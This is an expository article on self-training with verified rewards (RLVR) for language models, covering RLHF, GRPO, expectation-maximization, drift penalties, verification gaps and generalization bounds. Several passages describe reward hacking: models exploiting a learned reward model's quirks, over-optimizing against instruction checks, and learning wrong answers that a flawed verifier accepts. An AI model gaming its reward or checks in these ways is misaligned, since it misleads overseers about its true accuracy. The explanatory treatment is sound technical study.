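# Self-training with verified rewards as an alternative to human labels in language-model post-training

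## What human labels do in post-training and what a verifier replaces

Self-training with verified rewards trains a language model on answers it wrote itself. The model writes many answers to a problem, a procedure outside the model (such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a proof checker) marks each one right or wrong, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that passed. The most common form is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on it for work that used to depend on human labels, which are answers people wrote or choices they made between answers.

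Developers first train a language model on a large corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting base model has learned a great deal from the corpus but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training after next-token prediction on the corpus.

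### Learning from written answers and from choices

The recipe that most developers followed after 2022 uses human labels at two points. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set it out for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and with some 13,000 prompts they trained the base model GPT-3 to reproduce such answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it minimizes

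$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big].$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each token of the human answer as probable as possible, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

SFT needs someone who can write the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They also note that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses comparisons, in three steps.

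People first compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

The developers then fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$ is a network with parameters $\phi$ that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual assumption ties the numbers to the choices as follows, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser:

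$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. Fitting adjusts $\phi$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A high score means that people would probably prefer the answer to the others, but the answer can still be wrong.

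In the last step the model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model toward answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 more prompts for this, with no human labels attached. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r_\phi(x,y)\,\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

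Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. Training should raise the average score of the model's answers while keeping the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved by averaging, over the answers it now writes, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. If an answer is now ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its penalty is $\beta \ln 10$, or about 2.3 times $\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, already included this term. Liu and colleagues explain that the term is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a model that moves too far from its starting point may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

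The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### One term changes

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the report on the model mentioned above, introduced the name RLVR. They kept the RLHF objective and took out the reward model. In its place stands a verifier, a procedure that checks the answer:

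$$r_\phi(x,y) \;\longrightarrow\; v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer passes the check,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the formula can stay the same, though Lambert and colleagues used a reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1. With $\beta$ fixed, this makes the penalty for drifting count a tenth as much relative to the reward. Many later developers have dropped the penalty, which Lambert attributes to longer training runs and to the new reward being less prone to exploitation.

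The substitution looks small, but $r_\phi$ and $v$ are different kinds of thing. The reward model is an estimate of what people would choose, and its numbers have meaning only by comparison. The verifier is not an estimate of anybody's taste, and a 1 means the same on every problem. Nor does it need a single right answer. Lambert recalls that the method nearly got the name "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which would have been too narrow, because a programming task has many correct solutions and a test can recognize any of them. (Verifiers range from a plain comparison of numbers to proof checkers.)

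Self-training with verified rewards does not require reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used a simpler method. They sampled answers from the model, discarded those that failed the check, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. When the reward is 0 or 1, maximizing their training objective, $\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,]$, is equivalent to minimizing the SFT loss on answers that the model wrote and the verifier accepted.

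### One turn of the loop

One problem in Lambert's book is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and their sum, 77, is the reference answer, which is the known correct answer that the verifier holds.

The model writes eight answers, each with some working and a final number in a box, where a short program can find it. Sampling is random, so the answers vary. Suppose the boxes contain 77, 78, 77, 75, 58, 78, 86 and 77. The two 78s come from counting 1 as a prime, the 75 from leaving out 2, the 58 from stopping before 19, and the 86 from counting 9 as a prime.

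The verifier compares each number with 77 and returns 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

The model then trains on the graded answers. Singh and colleagues put the three passing answers into a fine-tuning set and discard the other five. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm instead compares each reward with the group's average, here 3/8, and makes answers that score above it more likely and those that score below it less likely. The next time the model attempts this problem, perhaps five of the eight answers pass. Training covers thousands of problems and returns to them. In their trial runs, Lambert and colleagues went through the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, about 13 times, and Lambert writes that some runs pass over a small set hundreds or thousands of times. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found little further gain after a couple of rounds.

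Nobody wrote out the working for this problem, and nobody judged it. The verifier checks only the boxed answer, so a solution that counts 1 as a prime and then makes the sum 1 too small also arrives at 77 and earns the same reward as a correct solution. In preliminary trials of a variant in which the model sees the correct answer beforehand and has to justify it, Singh and colleagues got substantially more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

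The loop also depends on the model succeeding some of the time. If all eight answers fail, there are none to keep, and if all eight pass, they receive the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal. Developers often estimate the success rate in advance, for instance by sampling 16 answers per problem, and keep the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

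Repeated sampling also supplies a measure that researchers use to judge this kind of training. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is average accuracy. Suppose a model answers four problems eight times each and gets 8, 3, 1 and 0 answers right. Its pass@1 is 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. Its pass@8 is three problems out of four, or 75%. For values of $k$ in between, one averages over every way of drawing $k$ answers from the eight. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the chance that a draw contains at least one of them is

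$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

At $k = 4$, the pass rates on the four problems are 100%, 93%, 50% and 0%, so pass@4 is 61%. If training then changes the counts to 8, 8, 0 and 0, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@8 falls to 50%. The model now reliably solves the second problem but no longer solves the third in eight tries, which average accuracy would not show.

### Why developers wanted the change

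Proponents first point to the cost of human labels. Lambert puts the price of collecting preference data in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and gives a six-week contract at about $500,000 as a smaller example. Some of the data is never used in a final model. The labels also become less useful as the model changes during training, because they help most when they concern answers from that model or a close relative. A reference answer doesn't have this problem. Once someone has established that the primes below 20 add up to 77, a program can mark any number of answers from any model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, stresses that this marking is instant, costs almost nothing, and gives the same score every time.

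Singh and colleagues put more weight on supply. Good human data is limited in quantity and variety, and for hard problems, only experts can write it.

Human labels are also noisy. The contractors who labeled the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model trained on the choices of some of them predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy. Some of the error is systematic, and Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the biases that models learn from the labels.

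The remaining argument is that a model in training can exploit a learned reward. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, the score from that reward model was still rising, but the gains no longer carried over to the other. From then on, the language model was learning the quirks of one reward model. Lambert regards this as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model.

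These four arguments are not equally strong. Cost and supply are reasons to replace human labels, but not necessarily with verifiers, because a strong language model can also write example answers or choose between answers. Lambert reports that such synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones in SFT, while the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. The argument from noise is weaker than it looks. Some of the disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors must have been carelessness, but some was presumably a real difference in taste, which a verifier doesn't settle because it works on questions where taste plays no part. The argument from exploitation seems the strongest, although the advantage is a matter of degree. A fixed program can also have flaws that a model exploits, and Lambert and colleagues found cases of over-optimization against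 their own checks on instruction-following.

All of this applies only where a check exists. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges this limit and leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned rewards. Open-ended requests are common. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers, about 57% called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering.

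### Four things that people supply

Calling this kind of training "supervision-free", or free of human data, can mean several things, because people contribute to post-training in four ways. They write worked solutions, make preference judgments, write problems and establish the reference answers, and build the verifier.

| What people supply | SFT on human answers | RLHF | Verified rewards | Majority-vote reward |
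|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Yes | In the SFT stage before it | No | No |
| Preference judgments | No | Yes | No | No |
| Problems with reference answers | Prompts only | Prompts only | Yes | Problems only |
| A verifier | No | No | Yes | Only code that compares answers |

Most methods that train on verified rewards remove worked solutions and preference judgments and keep the other two inputs. *CPMobius* (2026) introduces RLVR as a framework that does not rely on human feedback, which is right about preferences, but RLVR can still need reference answers and checking functions. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3, for example, ran on 29,946 prompts. Half came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, with their reference answers. The other half were instructions with checkable constraints, and each type of constraint needed its own checking function. The model had also gone through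 SFT and preference training before this stage, so the table's verified-rewards column describes one stage of a longer process.

The two remaining inputs, the reference answer and the verifier, can fail independently. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates errors in the reference answer from errors in the verifier. If the answer key for the prime problem said 78, training would reward answers that count 1 as a prime. If the key were right but the matching program could not parse "seventy-seven", a correct answer written that way would receive no reward. The paper also describes errors in large sets of reference answers as a persistent bottleneck.

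Like human labels, reference answers are expensive. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that the cost of obtaining them is often prohibitive in practice, and *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for RLVR with little labeled data, responds to the same problem. One way to avoid this cost is the majority-vote reward, which treats the model's most frequent answer as the reference answer. This works in the example above, where 77 appears three times and 78 only twice. If two more of the wrong answers had counted 1 as a prime, 78 would have won the vote, and training would have reinforced the error. Wang and colleagues warn that training on such labels is notoriously prone to collapse. Their method obtains true reference answers from people for a small set of selected problems and uses the model's own labels for the rest.

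## Theory of why training on checked answers works

When a model trains on its own answers, the only new information comes from the verifier, which marks each answer as pass or fail. Theorists have worked out how such a small signal can improve a model and how far the improvement can go.

### Filtering as expectation-maximization

The simplest method keeps the answers that pass the check and fine-tunes the model on them. Singh and colleagues derive this method from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Training should make a correct answer likely, but most problems have many correct solutions, and the hidden part is which one the model should write.

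Let $v(x,y)$ be the verifier's mark, 1 or 0, and let $s_\theta(x)$ be the model's success rate on problem $x$:

$$s_\theta(x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,v(x,y).$$

The aim is to raise $\log s_\theta(x)$, averaged over the training problems. The sum runs over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it directly. EM works with a lower bound instead. For any distribution $q$ over passing answers,

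$$\log s_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{v(x,y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]=:L(\theta,q),$$

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). EM then alternates between two steps.

The E-step holds the model fixed at its current parameters $\theta_t$ and picks the $q$ that makes the bound as large as possible:

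$$q_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; v(x,y)\,p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x).$$

The distribution $q$ gives wrong answers no weight and keeps correct answers in their relative proportions. Suppose the model writes a correct solution A 8% of the time, another correct solution B 2% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Then $q$ gives 80% to A and 20% to B. Developers can draw from $q$ without calculating it by sampling answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones.

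The M-step holds $q$ fixed and changes the model to make the kept answers as probable as possible, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues write it as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Neither step can lower the bound, so

$$L(\theta_{t+1},q_{t+1})\ge L(\theta_t,q_{t+1})\ge L(\theta_t,q_t).$$

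Singh and colleagues state this guarantee for $L$. With marks of 0 and 1, it extends to the success rate, because the bound equals $\log s_\theta(x)$ right after the E-step. The guarantee applies only to an average over the training problems, so the model can still get worse at individual training problems or at new ones. It also assumes exact steps, whereas in practice developers estimate $q$ from a limited number of samples and stop fine-tuning early. Singh and colleagues also restart from the base model in every round, which they found better for performance on other tasks.

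Discarding wrong answers loses information, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that it also keeps the training objective bounded, because the log-probability of a correct answer can't rise above zero. If the objective also rewards lowering the log-probability of a fixed set of wrong answers, it has no upper bound, since a log-probability can fall indefinitely, and trying to maximize it can wreck the model.

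### Average success or its logarithm

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average success rate, while EM maximizes the average of its logarithm. The difference matters most on hard problems. The gradient of the logarithm is

$$\nabla_\theta\log s_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{s_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x),$$

so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts 50 times as much as one that it solves half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives through a series:

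$$\log s=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-s)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-s)^k$ is the chance that $k$ samples all fail, which is one minus pass@k for that problem. Stopping after the first term leaves $s-1$, which is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective up to a constant. The later terms reward the model for solving the problem at least once in several tries.

In code, the two objectives differ only in a divisor. If $K$ of $N$ sampled answers pass, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the passing answers and divides by $N$. On average, dividing by $K$ instead gives the gradient of the first $N$ terms of the series. Taking more samples therefore brings the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it only reduces noise. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with standard methods on all the tasks in the paper.

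The derivation of the filtering method is also inexact. A strict E-step gives each problem a total weight of 1, however rarely the model solves it. The M-step formula above drops that normalization, so a problem with 30 passing answers counts ten times as much as a problem with three. The first gradient step from $\theta_t$ therefore follows exactly the gradient of average success, as plain reinforcement learning does. To follow the gradient of average log success instead, filter-and-fine-tune must weight problems equally.

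### How GRPO uses the wrong answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its R1 reasoning model, learns from failures as well. It turns the comparison with the group's average reward into a number for each answer, called the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The size of an answer's advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. GRPO also clips the updates, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the model.

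Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the (population) standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct answer gets $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46, as do the six negative ones. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general formula for a success rate $s$:

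$$A=\begin{cases}+\sqrt{(1-s)/s} & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\[2pt] -\sqrt{s/(1-s)} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

GRPO mainly reinforces the few correct answers when success is rare, and mainly penalizes the few wrong ones when success is common. With six of eight answers correct, the magnitudes above swap, so each wrong answer gets $-1.73$.

If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail in $0.99^8$, or about 92%, of groups, so most of the computation on that problem produces no signal. At 10%, all eight fail in 43% of groups. Larger groups help, but at a 1% success rate, even a group of 64 answers has a 53% chance of containing no success.

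Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. Taking the expectation of the GRPO update without clipping gives $\nabla s/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which can be set beside the two objectives from before:

| Success rate | Weight under average success | Weight under GRPO | Weight under log success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
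| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives extra weight to hard problems, though less than the logarithm does. It gives just as much extra weight to problems the model almost always solves, where there is little left to gain.

### The optimum under a drift penalty

The RLVR objective in its original form contains a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With that penalty in place, one can calculate where training would end if it worked perfectly. For a single problem, the objective is

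$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[v(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying the probability of each answer by $e^{v/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{v(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=(1-s)+s\,e^{1/\beta},$$

where $s$ is the success rate of the reference model. Substituting this into the objective gives

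$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this standard result implies for marks of 0 and 1. All correct answers are multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, and all wrong ones by $1/Z$. The odds of a correct answer therefore grow by $e^{1/\beta}$:

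$$\frac{s^*}{1-s^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of success grow by a factor of $e^2=7.39$. A model that starts with a 10% success rate has odds of 0.111, which rise to 0.821, a success rate of about 45%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% with the same penalty. This makes $\beta$ hard to interpret on its own, so Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead. A target of 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%.

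The optimum only re-weights answers the starting model could already give. In the earlier example, solution A rises from 8% to 36% and solution B from 2% to 9%, and A remains four times as likely as B. A solution with probability zero would stay at zero. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, 80% A and 20% B, which is also the distribution the E-step selects. In this idealized setting, filtering the starting model's answers and reinforcement learning with a weak penalty have the same target.

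Without any penalty, the target is no longer unique, because a model earns the maximum reward whether it always writes A, always writes B, or mixes the two in any proportion. The reward does not favor preserving variety, and many developers have dropped the penalty.

Dymetman argues that variety can disappear even with a small penalty, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture. Learning to produce one correct answer is easy, but keeping every correct answer in its original proportion requires coordinated changes throughout the model. In his example, each sequence has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the verifier accepts it if the first and last tokens match. The trained model predicts each token from the previous one alone, so it can't use the first token to predict the last. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat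 a single token, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of the nine valid sequences. A language model is far less limited than this one, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. Later tests of what RLVR adds to a base model measure whether variety shrinks in practice.

GRPO has a slightly different optimum because it divides the reward by the standard deviation. Mroueh shows that, ignoring clipping, each round sets the odds of success to the reference model's odds times $\exp(1/(\beta\sigma))$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the previous round. With $\beta=0.5$ and a starting success rate of 10%, $\sigma$ is 0.3, and the first round alone would raise the success rate to 99%, compared with 45% without the division. He proves that if the starting rate is neither 0 nor 100%, any rate at which this process settles is higher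 than the starting rate.

This prediction is more accurate about the direction of change than about its size. Mroueh trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with $\beta=0.1$. The model's average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and its success rate on questions that it never solved at the start barely changed, as the theory predicts. But at this $\beta$, the formula predicts a success rate of almost 100% on any question that the starting model solves at least 2% of the time. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The formula also assumes that training can set the answers to each question freely, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question, and this one was not trained on the test questions.

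A different reward can spread the improvement more evenly. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimum for a model whose objective is pass@k instead of average accuracy. The formula keeps its shape, but an effective penalty replaces $\beta$:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-s^*)^{k-1}}.$$

The penalty is weak when the problem is hard and grows as the success rate rises. With $\beta=0.5$ and $k=8$, a 10% success rate rises to about 30% instead of 45%, and a 1% success rate rises to about 20% instead of 7%. The model loses some reliability on problems it can already solve and gains more on those it rarely solves.

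### Finding rare successes

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax function, which turns a language model's outputs into probabilities, gives every token, and therefore every finite answer, a nonzero probability unless the sampling rules exclude it. Re-weighting could therefore, in principle, make any correct answer likely, but training can only reinforce answers that appear in a sample. If the model's success rate on a problem is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples will usually contain no correct answer to reinforce.

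If a model's success rate on a problem is $s$, the chance that $N$ independent samples contain no correct answer is $(1-s)^N$. To find at least one with 95% probability, developers need 299 samples at a success rate of 1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves a matching limit for methods that train on a fixed store of answers from the starting model. If the store contains no correct answer to a problem, weighting its contents differently cannot produce one. The paper also derives a rule that divides a sampling budget among problems in proportion to a quantity that contains $s(1-s)$. The expression $s(1-s)$ is largest at a success rate of 50%, which supports the common practice of training on problems that the model solves some of the time.

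In their statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun write that the hard part of RLHF is estimating a hidden reward from noisy human choices. With a verifier, the reward is usually much less noisy, but positive rewards may be rare, so the problem resembles estimating rare events. They consider the two methods complementary, since a verifier usually captures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

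A low initial success rate is less of a barrier than the formulas for a single problem imply. Each round draws its samples from the model improved by the previous round, so a success rate of 0.1% can become 1% and then 10%. Practice on easier problems may also raise the success rate on harder ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Most of this theory treats each problem separately and omits this transfer, which may account for much of the training's benefit.

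### Why checking can be easier than solving

For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that $83\times97=8{,}051$ takes one multiplication. A programmer can run a test suite in seconds on code that took a day to write, and a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows. Checking against an answer key is also easy, but only because somebody has already solved the problem.

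Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Take the answers of a generator $f$, let a verifier $g$ weight or filter them, and compare the average quality before and after:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f\text{ after filtering by }g\big)-J(f).$$

In their example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator writes five answers, of which three are right, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so the accuracy among accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. For a single problem, the gap works out as

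$$\text{gap}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $w$ is the verifier's weight and $u$ the true quality. Any verifier whose marks correlate positively with the truth therefore gives a positive gap, even if it makes many mistakes. Some of the answers must also be better than others, and fine-tuning must reproduce the filtered distribution closely enough not to lose the gain. Song and colleagues write the resulting improvement as at least the gap minus the fine-tuning error.

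They then measured the gap when models judge their own answers without an answer key, using base models from 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. Under nearly every method of judging, the smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, had no positive gap on mathematics, although they solved some of the questions. When larger models wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer, the gap, measured as a share of the room for improvement, grew with pre-training compute. The pattern was clearer when one model judged another's answers. On GSM8K, filtering the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2's answers with the 72-billion-parameter version's judgments raised accuracy by 24.9 points, while the reverse pairing lowered it by 4.1 points.

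These results suggest that verification is easier than generation only for some tasks and models. Most models showed no gap on questions that depend on recalling information, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. When a model trained repeatedly on its own judgments, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds. An external verifier doesn't have these limits. If it is always right, the filtered accuracy is 100% on every problem with at least one correct sample, regardless of model size.

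### Training on generated data without a check

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when models train on generated data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a verifier must be to prevent it. In their theory, a generator labels examples and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correctly labeled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labeled one with probability $\psi$. A new model then trains only on the kept examples.

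After filtering, correct labels are in the majority if $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$. Rearranging gives a breakdown point for the generator's error rate:

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if $p<p_\star$ and perfectly wrong if $p>p_\star$. The breakdown point $p_\star$ is 50% with no filtering, where $\phi=\psi$, and 100% with a perfect verifier. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 75%, so the new model becomes accurate even if the generator is wrong 70% of the time. This all-or-nothing result comes from the setting, in which a simple linear model chooses between two labels and errors average out, and it may not hold for problems with many possible wrong answers.

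In a more realistic experiment, they trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices. It came within 1% of the correct values on 20.2% of test cases. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time. The model often generated a correct answer but rated an incorrect one as more probable.

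Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers on the generator's output. Without verification, even 10 million generated examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones. They call this close to the theoretical threshold, although the generator's error rate of roughly 80% would make that threshold noticeably higher.

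In a second experiment, on news summaries, the result depended on which verifier selected the training data. A model trained on only the eighth of generated summaries that best matched human-written ones outperformed a model trained on all the human-written summaries. Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 is a stronger summarizer than Llama-2, which generated the summaries, so being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee being good at judging another model's attempts.

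### From training problems to new ones

The results so far concern problems that the model trains on, or data drawn without limit, and don't show whether the gains carry over to new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) partly answer this question in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds performance on unseen data by how simple the learned change is. A change that takes few bits to describe has little room to memorize hundreds of thousands of answers.

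Let $m$ be the number of training problems, $n$ the number of sampled answers per problem, and $C$ the size in bits of the compressed change to the model's parameters. For a 0/1 reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy on new problems}\;\ge\;\text{training accuracy}-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

To handle the randomness of generated answers in the proof, Zhu and colleagues draw all the random numbers in advance, so each answer is a fixed function of the problem, those numbers and the model.

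The bound is useful only if the change is small. With the 456,285 mathematics problems in Zhu and colleagues' study, 64 answers per problem and $\delta=0.05$, a change of 5,000 bits weakens the guarantee by about 7 percentage points. A change of a million bits, which is still tiny for a language model, weakens it by 98 points, making it worthless. Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a normal model with RLVR, then trained a student to imitate it while changing very few parameters, and rounded those parameters to five possible values. The student kept between 84% and 97% of the first model's accuracy.

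For a 4-billion-parameter model, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's by 9% to 51% across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and was within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. The student therefore could not have only memorized its training problems. However, the guarantee covers the compressed student, not the model that RLVR produced directly. It applies to new problems from the same source as the training set, and nobody has shown that the necessary compression works for much larger models. The theorem also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems, which it would not be if the pre-training corpus contained them.

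### What happens if the verifier is wrong

Most of these results also assume that the verifier marks answers correctly, but the proofs for EM, GRPO and the drift penalty don't need that assumption because they work for any marks of 0 and 1. If the verifier makes mistakes, the theorems still hold, but for the rate at which answers pass the check instead of the rate at which they are correct. The generalization bound would likewise guarantee that the model passes the same flawed check on new problems.

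Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and a wrong answer that it rejects 85% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum raises correct answers to 38% and accepted errors to 19%. A weaker penalty raises both further, toward 67% and 33%. Accuracy improves, but a third of the accepted answers are wrong both before and after training, because the optimum multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors by the same factor. If accepted errors are easier to learn than correct solutions, a real model can end up with a worse mixture.

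Feng and colleagues allow for verifier mistakes, and their breakdown point shows that a verifier can make many of them and still help. But they assume that the verifier judges each example independently, with fixed error rates. The model's answers change during training, and if the verifier always accepts one type of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it more often. Experiments with deliberately damaged verifiers test how much error the training tolerates in practice.

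## Which tasks can be checked automatically

Training raises the share of answers that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct, so its usefulness for a task depends on how well a program can grade the answers. For some tasks, a program can do this almost perfectly with very little computation. For others, the available checks are slow, unreliable or cover only one aspect of a good answer.

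### What makes a check useful

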